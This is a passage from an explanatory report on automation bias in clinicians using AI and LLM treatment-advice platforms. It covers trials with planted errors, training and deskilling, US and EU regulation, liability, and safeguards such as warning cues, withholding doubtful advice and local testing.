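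Training could explain that difference, but so could the physicians' baseline scores. Physicians who score 43% on their own have much more reason to copy the LLM than physicians who score 74%. Similarly, oncologists at Hackensack who did not specialise in breast cancer changed their decisions far more often than breast cancer specialists did. The trials also used different LLMs and took place in different countries, the United States and Pakistan.

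Qazi's other trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested whether trained physicians catch errors. From June to August 2025, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's suggestions. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the suggestions for three of the cases.

| | Suggestions unaltered | Errors in three of six cases |
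|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Right diagnosis ranked first | 90.5% | 76.1% |

The averages in the right-hand column understate the harm from the planted errors, because only three of the six cases contained them. If the physicians did as well as the other group on the three error-free cases, they averaged about 62% on the three with errors, on both measures. The errors probably lowered scores even more among the physicians who read them, since NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted the LLM at all.

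### What an untrained group would have shown

Even after 20 hours of training, physicians in the trial scored 14 points lower, after statistical adjustment, when the advice contained planted errors. As Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained group, so the result does not establish whether the training helped. The training prevented nearly half of the loss if untrained physicians would have lost 25 points, but none of it if they would also have lost 14.

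They might even have lost less than 14. Training doctors to use a tool well may also make them like it more. *When Do Physicians Trust AI?* (2026) reports that physicians with previous exposure to AI were more confident in their decisions and had a higher opinion of AI decision support, and takes this as a sign that training is important. But the finding is about confidence, not the ability to find mistakes. Confidence also rose with training among the staff at MD Anderson.

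To measure a course's effect, researchers would have to randomly assign doctors to take it now or later, then test both groups with a mix of right and wrong advice. If the test included only wrong advice, a course could seem to work simply by making doctors suspicious of everything. By the earlier arithmetic, a course that raised the share of bad advice a doctor rejects from 30% to 60% would have no net benefit if the doctor also started to reject 10% of the good advice.

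Trials like this are hard to find in medicine. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) comes fairly close, although it had no untrained group either. Second-year medical students attended a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then worked on a diagnostic case. The 185 students in the sample ranked the possible diagnoses, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Sixty-five became more accurate and 26 less accurate. Both groups rated the chatbot as more influential than the other students did, so they knew it had changed their minds but apparently not whether their answers had improved. The weakest students gained most, as in most of the experiments on experience.

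### Practising on failures

A course can warn doctors that software fails or let them experience a failure. The engineering psychologists Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey compared these approaches in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*. They had 24 people operate a simulated plant with an automated system that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some experienced faults for which the system raised no alarm, while the others only heard that the system might fail.

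The people who had experienced missed alarms were later less likely to overlook a fault when the system stayed silent, but no less likely to follow a wrong diagnosis. They had learned to watch only for the kind of failure they had experienced.

If doctors learn in the same way, a course for oncologists would need to cover several kinds of error. A trainee who has seen a platform leave out hormone therapy may start to check for omissions but still accept chemotherapy that the patient does not need. This is tentative because the experiment was small and did not involve clinicians, but both kinds of error matter in medicine. Sánchez describes a study in which ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service looked at cancers that an AI system had missed. Their median detection rate was 71% without the system and 39% with it.

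*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, is more pessimistic. It concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions" and affects experts as well as novices, and teams as well as individuals. Training could still be useful without preventing the bias entirely. Bahner and colleagues did reduce one kind of error, and a course that halved the harm from bad advice would be well worth 20 hours. But if teams are also susceptible, a tumour board that sees a platform's advice before its own discussion may not be much of a safeguard.

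Seeing a system make errors can also lead doctors to trust it too little. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, describes studies in which clinicians' trust collapsed after they saw errors, even though the system was performing within its expected limits. An oncologist who gives up on a platform after its first mistake loses its good advice. A course that plants errors in half its cases, as Qazi's team did for its experiment, should therefore tell doctors how often the real platform is wrong.

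### Is a wrong machine worse than a wrong colleague?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied to the trial of 44 physicians that wrong information from a human colleague misleads doctors too. Sánchez cites a study that offers some support for this. Physicians received the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert, and their diagnoses suffered to a similar extent. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu think the aim should be calibrated trust, which means trusting advice as much as its reliability warrants. This is close to what the field also calls appropriate reliance.

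The reply is a good objection to the idea that machines are especially misleading. It is less reassuring about platforms, because a mistaken colleague misleads only the few doctors who ask, while a platform can give the same bad advice about every similar patient in every hospital that uses it. Doctors also learn over the years which colleagues to ask about what. With a platform, they would have to relearn which questions it answers well after each major update.

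How much a doctor should defer to AI also depends on which of them is better at the task. According to an August 2026 JAMA essay, as reported by Medical Economics, where AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, it is also better than doctors and AI together. The essay is an opinion piece that draws on data, and Qazi's trial of 60 physicians is consistent with its claim. On such tasks, a course that encourages doctors to overrule the software more often could make their results worse.

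Treatment choice in oncology probably includes tasks of both kinds. For a typical patient with early breast cancer, doctors who overruled the Chinese platform that Han and colleagues tested usually departed from the guidelines. But guidelines cover patients like the 78-year-old woman with heart failure less fully, and her oncologist may have information about her that the platform lacks. A useful course would teach oncologists to distinguish these two kinds of patient, which mostly requires knowledge of cancer.

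### Learning on the job in Nairobi

The best evidence that clinicians improve by working with AI comes from primary care in Kenya, and it covers both diagnosis and treatment. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied AI Consult, a tool built on GPT-4o, at Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi. The tool reads the patient's record as the clinician fills it in and responds with green, yellow or red. A red response opens a warning that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. Most of the clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year of supervised practice.

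The study covered 39,849 visits to 106 clinicians, some with the tool and some without. Independent physicians who reviewed the records found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or about one fewer treatment error for every 14 visits. Among patients whose clinicians had the tool, 3.8% said they did not feel better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

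The share of visits in which the tool's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% over the study, which suggests that clinicians learned to avoid problems before the tool pointed them out. Korom and colleagues, some of whom work for Penda or OpenAI, interpret this as clinicians improving their own practice.

Some of the fall may reflect better record-keeping rather than better judgement. Penda had set the tool to show red when vital signs such as blood pressure were missing, so a clinician could avoid many warnings by always recording them. Penda was also still adjusting the tool early in the study, which could have changed how often red appeared. The clinicians had the tool throughout, so the fall does not show whether they would keep their new habits without it.

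Penda's clinicians learned to make fewer mistakes of their own, but nobody tested whether they became better at noticing the tool's mistakes, which is the skill oncologists need when a platform is wrong. A clinician who learns to avoid red warnings will also pick up the tool's errors. Patients still benefit if the tool is right much more often than the clinician.

### When outcomes contradict the software

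Doctors might also learn about a platform's errors by seeing what happens to their patients. Vinas, Blanco and Matute tested this in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026), in the experiments mentioned earlier on an invented disease. Unlike most of this research, these experiments concern treatment.

Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients, one at a time. An AI system had supposedly classified 30 as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as less sensitive. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless because the drug's effectiveness was the same in both groups. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

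| | Effective drug (105 physicians) | Useless drug (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovered without it | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients who received it | 89.3% | 78.3% |
| "Less sensitive" patients who received it | 55.7% | 36.8% |
| Rating for "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rating for "less sensitive" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both | 50 | 0 |

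The labels affected the physicians' decisions and their conclusions. With the effective drug, the average physician left about 13 of the 30 "less sensitive" patients untreated, compared with three of the "highly sensitive" ones. By a rough calculation, that difference meant five fewer recoveries per physician.

The physicians given the useless drug had enough information to discover that it didn't work. On average, they left 19 of the 30 "less sensitive" patients untreated, and about 13 of those would have recovered anyway, the same proportion as with the drug. They still rated the drug 47 out of 100 for this group. Because they acted on the label, they left only six or seven of the "highly sensitive" patients untreated on average, and so collected less of the evidence that could have shown the label was wrong.

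In both experiments, the rating for "highly sensitive" patients was close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Perhaps many physicians judged the drug by how often treated patients recovered, without considering how many patients recovered without it. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern in members of the public.

Vinas and colleagues partly defend the physicians. Doctors normally work with classifications that others have tested carefully, and respecting them is usually sensible. These physicians knew nothing else about the disease, and nobody told them whether the AI system had been tested. That could justify following the labels at first, but it does little to justify the ratings after 60 patients. The physicians came from an online panel, and many worked in general practice. The researchers suspect that doctors with more research training might do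 better, a group that could well include many oncologists.

Some real cancer tests, such as the ArteraAI Prostate Test, produce similar labels. Trial data support Artera's labels, unlike those of the invented system. But an oncologist who acts on Artera's labels will see very few of the men marked as likely to benefit go without hormone therapy, so the oncologist's own experience would be unlikely to reveal whether the labels were wrong for some kind of patient.

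Oncologists also get much worse feedback than the physicians in the experiment, who learned each outcome immediately. An oncologist would have to track around 60 women like the 78-year-old for ten years to be reasonably sure that Predict's 12-point overestimate of their survival wasn't due to chance. Working out whether chemotherapy had helped them would be even harder, because the oncologist can't see how each woman would have fared with the other choice. Oncologists can learn from experience that a platform misreads scanned letters, but they probably can't learn that it overrates a drug this way.

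### Failing to notice a decline

Doctors may not notice when software starts to fail. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 people to classify 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Final-year medical students made up 37.5% of the group, and the rest were residents and experienced physicians. The participants learned beforehand that the AI system had been 96% accurate in testing, but it was right about nine of the first ten recordings, six of the second ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten.

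Participants' accuracy fell from 81.5% in the first ten recordings to 58.3% in the last set, where the advice was always wrong, so they must have overruled it more than half the time. But only 12.5% mentioned afterwards, without prompting, that the system had become less reliable, and 37.5% did when the researchers asked directly about changes. Experience made no detectable difference.

Half the participants had to classify each recording themselves before seeing the advice. These first judgements stayed equally accurate throughout the experiment, but participants became less confident in them. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the reported 96% led people to question their own judgement rather than the system's.

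The decline was faster and more extreme than a hospital is likely to see, and in the last ten recordings the picture of the sound wave did not match the sound. Both should have made the failure easier to notice. A treatment platform might decline less noticeably, for example by continuing to recommend an old regimen after a better one appears, as Watson did for metastatic bowel cancer in Korea. Someone who relied on the platform to keep up with bowel cancer treatment might not have known about the newer drugs.

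### Losing a skill

Doctors have long worried about deskilling, but Sánchez found direct evidence of it in only one study, by Budzyń and colleagues, which concerned detection. Nineteen experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed colonoscopies to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. The centres then introduced software that highlights possible adenomas on screen. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before and the three months after its introduction.

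Before the software was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. When they worked without it afterwards, the figure was 22.4% of 648 patients. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients. The confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true fall could have been small or quite serious.

The two periods included different patients, who were not assigned at random, so something other than the software may have caused the fall. Even if the software was responsible, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Doctors who are used to a screen that highlights adenomas may watch less closely when it doesn't, and their attention might recover within weeks. The study did not follow the doctors long enough to tell.

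In a trial of 685 patients that Sánchez also reviews, the same kind of software raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8% while it was in use. A hospital that always had the software running might therefore accept some loss of unaided skill. That loss is harder to justify with treatment platforms, because oncologists use the same knowledge to choose a treatment unaided and to notice when a platform recommends a bad one.

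### Trainees who learn with a platform

Unlike the Polish doctors, who had a skill to lose, an oncology trainee who consults a platform from the first week may never learn to choose treatments alone. Abdulnour and colleagues call this "never-skilling". So far this is mainly a fear. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* (2026) attributes warnings about premature acceptance among less experienced learners to opinion papers and surveys. In surveys, many medical students report using AI, including 80% of 438 students in Austria, but *When AI Becomes the First Consultant* (2026) cautions that such figures are not direct evidence of dependence or poorer reasoning.

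In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 111 novice medical students to different kinds of AI explanation. Misleading explanations made the students' diagnoses significantly less accurate, while correct explanations did not significantly improve accuracy compared with no explanation. If the same held for treatment decisions, a platform's misleading explanations would harm trainees' decisions more than its correct ones would improve them. But the experiment tested diagnosis, and it did not measure the effects of years of daily use.

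Trainees who learn the platform's mistakes along with its good advice ("mis-skilling") would be especially hard to spot. Suppose a platform is right for 90% of patients and a trainee has learned to make the same choice every time. The trainee will also be right for 90%, even with the platform switched off, so a supervisor who looks only at overall accuracy will rate them well above the doctor in the earlier example, who was right for 75%. Yet the trainee will catch none of the platform's errors, while that doctor could have caught some.

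Qualified oncologists may have a milder version of the problem when they work outside their own field. A lung cancer specialist who covers a breast clinic for two years could learn a good deal about breast cancer by looking up each decision. If the specialist accepted a platform's reasonable advice instead, they could finish the two years knowing little more than when they started. Even so, their patients might well receive better treatment, so the platform could be worth using.

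Experts have suggested ways to protect trainees, but few have tested them. In OncLive's *AI Integration into Clinical Practice Calls for Thoughtful Discretion and Cautionary Measures* (2026), R. Lor Randall, an orthopaedic surgeon at the University of California Davis cancer centre, wants educators to monitor whether trainees understand what they learn with AI. He also tells AI tools to challenge his ideas instead of agreeing with them. This is free and seems sensible, but a trainee still has to judge whether the challenge is right. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested warning cues in physicians who already had AI training.

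Trainees could also commit to a plan before they see the platform's, which supervisors who use the DEFT-AI method ask them to do. In the heart-sound experiment, judging first did not make people's final answers more accurate, but Schlicker and colleagues think it may help doctors keep their diagnostic skills. The same could be true of choosing treatments, because the trainee practises making the decision. A training programme could check whether it helps by giving its trainees written cases to treat without the platform at the start and end of each year. Some of the cases should be ones that the platform is known to get wrong, because a trainee who has only learned to repeat its advice would get all the others right.

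## What keeps patients safe when the user cannot judge the advice?

Nobody has yet shown that training makes oncologists better at rejecting bad advice, so hospitals need safeguards that work when the user misses an error. US and European rules offer less protection than they could, because both assume that the user is competent to review the software's recommendations.

### The US exemption

In the United States, software that recommends treatments can count as a medical device, and the FDA can then require evidence that it is safe and effective. The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 exempted some of this software. As Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, explain, exempt software has to meet four criteria:

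1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from instruments such as gene sequencers.
2. It works from ordinary medical information, such as records, trials and guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision with recommendations and does not issue a directive.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that he or she does not rely primarily on the software.

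The FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (29 January 2026), recommends that makers meet the fourth criterion by naming the intended users and patients, describing in plain language how they developed and tested the software, and giving enough detail for a clinician to judge whether the data represent the patient. The software should also point out missing information about that patient. Several of the FDA's examples are close to oncology.

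| Software | Exempt? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks approved chemotherapy drugs by their results in clinical studies | Yes | Supplies the full study reports, the strength of each study, the closest matches to the patient and the drugs' warnings |
| Ranks approved depression treatments in the same way | No | Does not supply the full reports or identify the closest matches |
| Suggests follow-up after a mammogram, using a model trained on 100,000 cases | No | Gives too little detail about its inputs, its data and what influenced the advice |
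| Lists approved lung cancer drugs after the doctor enters the result of an authorised mutation test | Yes | Uses a single result with an established meaning |
| Recommends approved drugs from a file of the patient's genetic variants | No | Analyses a pattern from a gene sequencer |

The chemotherapy example is exempt partly because the FDA expects its intended user to have "sufficient time and training" to assess the studies. Makers do not generally have to show that users can assess them, although the guidance mentions that some may need usability testing. The guidance defines a health professional as anyone licensed to provide care, including dentists and physical therapists, and leaves the maker to name the intended user.

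Both parts of that expectation are doubtful. Many doctors who were shown the details of a weak cancer study still believed it showed a clinical benefit, and the physicians in the myeloma experiment received much of the information that the FDA recommends but rarely changed their choices because of it. As for time, the FDA denies the exemption to software for urgent decisions because automation bias increases when users cannot consider other information. Choosing chemotherapy is not urgent in that sense, but a tumour board that spends a minute on each patient has no time to open a study report either.

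LLM tools may have trouble meeting the rule because the FDA wants the user to understand how the software's logic applied to the patient, and an LLM's explanation may not describe what led to its answer. A tool that names a single regimen would also normally fail the third criterion. But the FDA does not intend to enforce its requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This exception depends on someone judging that only one option is appropriate, and an inexperienced user would struggle to dispute that judgment.

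Lawyers disagree about how much the 2026 revision changed. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) describes a more hands-off approach that lets more products reach the market without FDA review. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) points out that the approach to urgent decisions remains the same. For cancer treatment, the FDA still leaves some platforms unreviewed on the assumption that a competent professional will check them. If the professional cannot, perhaps nobody outside the company has checked the platform.

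### The EU's AI Act

The European Union regulates more of this software and also expects users to be competent. Its AI Act divides duties between providers and deployers. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines providers as those that develop AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers as those that use them professionally. A hospital that uses a platform is a deployer.

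Article 4 of the EU's AI Act used to oblige providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, weakened this duty. Providers and deployers must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but they need not guarantee "any specific level" in any individual. The stated reasons are that the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller ones in particular. A hospital can therefore comply by running a course, even if its oncologists still cannot spot bad advice afterwards.

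Articles 14 and 26 apply only to high-risk systems, which include medical AI according to Kaddu-Mulindwa and colleagues. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can interpret the output, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse recommendations. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires hospitals to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority". The 2026 amendment did not change that sentence, as the current text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows.

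Neither article binds medical devices yet. The amendment moved their start date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A system already on the market by then does not have to meet the new requirements until its maker significantly changes the design. The Commission may also limit some requirements, including Article 14 but not Article 26, where product law already protects patients equally well. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify where.

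Article 26 comes closest to addressing the problem of the inexperienced oncologist, but it sets no test of competence. A hospital could appoint someone who understands the software but knows little about breast cancer, or the reverse. The article will probably also fail to cover much of oncologists' actual use of AI. Whether software is a medical device depends largely on the purpose its maker gives it, so a general chatbot that an oncologist consults about a regimen will usually fall outside both articles.

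### Who is liable for an error

Suppose the 78-year-old woman receives the chemotherapy the platform recommended, and it damages her heart further. A court would generally ask whether her oncologist acted as a competent colleague would have. Her heart failure was in the record, so the court would probably find the oncologist at fault, regardless of the software's advice.

The AI Act creates duties towards regulators but gives an injured patient no claim for compensation. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier for claimants to prove their case against AI companies, but formally withdrew it in October 2025. Claims based on fault therefore remain a matter for national law, which judges the doctor by professional standards. This is why Kaddu-Mulindwa and colleagues defend the view of the 22 of 25 Luxembourg respondents who expected to carry the main legal responsibility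 for AI errors.

Patients may find it easier to sue makers under the revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by December 2026. It extends strict liability to software, so a patient has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. Causation will often be hard to prove in oncology, because nobody can know how the patient would have done on another treatment.

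In a survey of American oncologists by Hantel and colleagues, 90.7% said that AI developers should be responsible for medico-legal problems, 47.1% said physicians should and 43.1% said hospitals should. Respondents could name more than one. This differs from the Luxembourg result but does not contradict it, because the Luxembourg doctors were describing who they expected would be responsible, not who should be.

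Liability gives oncologists a motive to check advice but not the ability to do so. It may also distort their decisions, since a doctor who fears a lawsuit might reject good advice from a distrusted platform, or follow bad advice because departing from it would look worse in court. The developers' share of liability matters for safety too, because only they can correct how a platform weighs evidence. Kaddu-Mulindwa and colleagues suggest that hospitals indemnify their doctors, which would spread the cost of errors but not prevent them.

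### Deciding first and asking a senior

An easy safeguard is to have doctors record their own choice before they see the platform's, but this probably achieves little by itself. In the myeloma experiment, many physicians still switched to the model's choice after recording their own. In the heart-sound experiment, recording an answer first did not make final answers more accurate. Nobody seems to have compared oncologists who record their choice first with those who do not.

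A doctor's recorded choice is more useful when it determines which cases a senior doctor reviews. In the earlier example, the doctor alone was right for 75% of patients and the platform for 90%. Among 400 patients, the platform is wrong for 40, and the doctor alone would have been right for 30 of those. If the doctor rejects the bad advice in half of those 30 cases, the other 15 patients get the wrong treatment because the doctor gave up the right one.

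If a hospital sends a senior doctor every case in which the treating doctor's first choice differed from the platform's, the senior doctor will see all 15 of these patients. Many hospitals might instead ask for a second opinion only when a doctor wants to overrule the platform, but that would miss all 15, because in each case the doctor ended up agreeing with the software. Reviewing every initial difference would require 120 to 130 reviews for every 400 patients, and would still miss mistakes that the doctor and the platform share. The software should compare the two choices, since doctors can misjudge whether they agree with a platform.

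Senior doctors are better than juniors at spotting wrong advice, but the mammography experiment showed that it can mislead them too. Reviewers would probably judge best if they saw two unlabelled plans, as the panel in Bangkok did, and didn't know which one the trainee finally chose. Tumour boards could do the same, or could agree on a plan before anyone opens the platform, as the head and neck cancer board did. No trial has tested any of these arrangements as a safeguard by using deliberately wrong cancer advice, and none of them will work with only a minute per patient. A board that reviewed only the disagreements would at least have more time for each.

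Hospitals could also require trainees to get a senior's approval before acting on a platform's advice. The evidence for this comes from experiments, mostly in specialties other than oncology, in which trainees caught the fewest errors. Requiring approval is more sensible than barring trainees from the platform, because novices benefit greatly from good advice. But a rule for trainees would not cover qualified oncologists working outside their field, such as a lung cancer specialist in a breast clinic. A rule based on how often the doctor treats the patient's type of tumour would cover both groups.

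### Withholding doubtful advice

A platform could also withhold its advice when that advice is likely to be wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this outside oncology, with 259 clinicians from nine US states who treat hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. These patients may need antibiotics, diuretics, steroids or some combination, depending on whether they have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

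Each clinician first treated three written cases without AI, then six with an AI system that estimated how likely each disease was. The system showed 125 clinicians all of its estimates. For the other 134, it hid the estimates that the researchers had marked for withholding, about 89% of which were wrong, and instead displayed a message that the model "defers to you". The table covers only the estimates marked for withholding.

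| | No AI | Estimate shown | Estimate withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians did not give | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding wrong estimates led to fewer errors than showing them, but not fewer than working without AI. It removed the extra unnecessary treatment but none of the extra undertreatment, which Jabbour and colleagues consider the more dangerous error in respiratory failure. The difference in accuracy (62% versus 55%) could be due to chance, but the increase in undertreatment was statistically significant.

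Clinicians apparently did not treat the message as neutral, even though they had to confirm before starting that it could appear whether or not the system predicted the condition. Some may have taken the missing estimate to mean that the disease was absent, or given more thought to diseases with a visible estimate. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used decision-support software in practice, but by only 2 points among those who had. Experience may help, but the experienced group also included more physicians and older clinicians, and the study was too small to compare such groups reliably.

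Withholding advice would be much harder on a real platform. The researchers used the correct diagnoses to decide what to hide, but a platform has to estimate when it is wrong, and LLMs often give wrong answers with high confidence. A platform could more easily withhold advice for the kinds of patient for whom testers have found it unreliable.

In cancer care, a doctor may mistake missing advice for advice against a treatment. If a platform recommends hormone therapy for the 78-year-old woman but leaves the chemotherapy line empty, her oncologist may assume that she does not need chemotherapy. It would probably be safer if the platform showed why the advice is missing and what to do next, for example that it has data on few women over 75 with heart failure and that a tumour board should discuss her case. That wording would need to be tested in a separate trial, because the clinicians in this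 trial misread a message even though the researchers had taken care to explain it.

### Warning cues

Another option is to attach a warning to the advice. Qazi and colleagues tested this in 72 physicians with AI training, who worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberately inserted, clinically significant errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy score with a traffic light. The score was an average from three LLMs of different families.

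Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole benefit came from the three cases with errors, it would be about 15 points in each. That is a substantial effect for a safeguard that takes seconds to read. In the earlier trial of 44 trained physicians, errors in half the cases had lowered scores by 14 points overall. However, the interval is wide, and the true benefit could be very small. The group received both cues together, so the trial cannot show which helped.

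This safeguard suits inexperienced users particularly well because they need only notice a red light rather than find the flaw themselves. A trainee who sees one still needs someone to ask, because the light does not supply the right answer.

The trial concerned diagnosis, and the results could differ for cancer treatment. Half of the recommendations in the trial were wrong, which is probably far more than on a good platform. If a platform is right nine times in ten, even a fairly accurate warning system will produce many false alarms. Suppose it flags 80% of the bad advice and 10% of the good. Out of 100 recommendations, it will flag eight wrong ones and nine right ones, so an oncologist who rejects everything with a red light will reject slightly more good advice than bad. A red light should therefore prompt a check or a call to a colleague.

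The other difficulty is that LLMs can share mistakes. Every tested model got the same hundreds of guideline questions wrong. On such questions, three LLMs might well give a wrong recommendation a green light, and a doctor who has learned to trust the light would then be less likely to question it. A second check should fail in different ways from the LLM, as checking the advice against the drug's label or a current guideline would.

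AI Consult, the tool in the Nairobi clinics, instead used traffic lights to check the clinician's own plan. An oncology platform could do the same. The doctor would then have to think about every patient, and the software could not suggest a bad plan before the doctor had made one, although a wrong red light could still lead the doctor to abandon a good plan.

### Local testing and error review

Before any patient depends on a platform, a hospital can check it for errors by running it on past cases and having specialists judge the results. This would show whether it recommends drugs that the local insurer does not cover, or fails to read the hospital's scanned letters. Rigshospitalet decided against Watson after a small test with invented patients.

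Small tests are much worse at ruling out rare errors. If a hospital tests *n* cases and finds no serious error, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*. A clean result in 100 cases is compatible with a serious error in 3% of patients, and a clean result in 30 cases is compatible with one in 10%. A hospital that sees ten women over 75 with breast cancer and heart failure each year would need three years of records to collect 30 cases. It took a national registry to reveal Predict's overestimate in older women. Testing the platform on particular kinds of patient is therefore a job for registries, regulators or groups of hospitals, while a single hospital is better placed to check that it works with the hospital's own records, drugs and procedures. Someone also has to repeat the tests after each major update.

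Kaddu-Mulindwa and colleagues suggest that hospitals keep a log of the platform's use and include its output in morbidity and mortality meetings, where doctors review deaths and complications, but they do not test either idea. The log would need to record the platform's version, the facts it used, its advice, the doctor's first choice and the final decision so that staff could trace where an error arose.

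The meetings would probably catch a case like Watson's recommendation of bevacizumab for a man with severe bleeding, if a doctor had followed it. They would be much less likely to catch unnecessary chemotherapy that a woman tolerated, or a recurrence six years after a poor choice. Reviewers should therefore also examine a random sample of cases in which nothing seemed to go wrong, and extra cases from groups the platform may serve badly. If a platform is exempt from device rules in the United States, the FDA's reporting duties for faulty devices do not apply to it, so this review may be the only systematic check after sale.

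### Trained users or tested platforms

These safeguards divide opinion over whether safety should rest chiefly on the people who use a platform or on its design and testing.

Those who favour trained users can point out that no test covers every patient. Only the oncologist can learn that the woman with heart failure becomes breathless on the stairs, or that she would accept a higher risk of recurrence to avoid chemotherapy. Doctors also use tools not designed for oncology, and the safeguards in an approved platform will not protect a patient whose doctor has asked a general chatbot. Design can also backfire, as it did in the withholding trial, where silence had seemed safe before researchers tested it on clinicians. Those who had used decision-support software before seemed to cope with it better.

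The evidence so far is better for design and testing than for training. Warning cues improved the scores of trained physicians, while no comparable trial shows that a course makes users better at rejecting bad advice. A correction to a platform also reaches every user at once, including those who would never take a course. Some errors are almost impossible for even a well-trained individual to detect, because they appear only in the records of thousands of patients.

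It seems reasonable to make each party responsible for the errors it is best placed to detect. Makers and outside testers should be responsible for how a platform weighs evidence, for its accuracy in different groups of patients and for keeping it up to date. The oncologist should be responsible for the facts about the patient, the patient's wishes, and whether anything about the patient makes the advice doubtful. An inexperienced oncologist would then still need to know a good deal about cancer, but would not have to detect a flaw in a statistical model. Current rules for exempt platforms in the United States come close to the reverse, since the maker discloses how the software works and the user is supposed to judge whether that is good enough.

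### A hospital without specialists

Most of these safeguards require a specialist. A small hospital with no oncologist, or with only one who treats every type of tumour, may have no senior reviewer and no tumour board. Avoiding platforms altogether would also put its patients at risk, because they would then depend on doctors who are often out of date on their disease.

An invented example shows how refusal could harm patients. Of 100 patients, 80 are typical and 20 are frail, with other serious illnesses. The platform is right for 95% of the typical patients and 60% of the frail ones. The local doctor is right for 75% of the typical patients and 70% of the frail ones. A specialist reached by phone at a regional centre is right for 90% of the frail patients.

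| Policy | Typical patients treated correctly (of 80) | Frail patients treated correctly (of 20) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the platform | 60 | 14 | 74 |
| Always follow it | 76 | 12 | 88 |
| Follow it for typical patients only | 76 | 14 | 90 |
| Follow it for typical patients and phone the specialist about frail ones | 76 | 18 | 94 |

Refusing the platform would leave 14 more patients with the wrong treatment than following it blindly. But blind use would harm the frail patients, who do better with the local doctor. The best policy takes 20 phone calls and requires the doctor only to recognise which patients are frail, not to judge the recommendations. It depends on someone having discovered that the platform does badly with frail patients, which a small hospital cannot do alone.

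With different figures, refusal could easily be the better choice. If the platform were right for only 70% of typical patients, perhaps because it recommended drugs that the hospital could not obtain, the local doctor would do better without it. A platform that occasionally recommends a lethal combination could also do more harm than a doctor who is often slightly out of date. The results from Nairobi suggest that clinicians with little specialist support can benefit, but the study was in primary care.

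Article 26 requires a hospital to assign oversight of a high-risk platform to competent people. Read strictly, this might prevent a hospital without a breast cancer specialist from using such a platform for breast cancer, although its patients could have the most to gain. But the article does not require the overseers to work on site. A regional cancer centre could oversee the platform for several small hospitals, test it on their pooled records, and take calls about the patients for whom it is least reliable.
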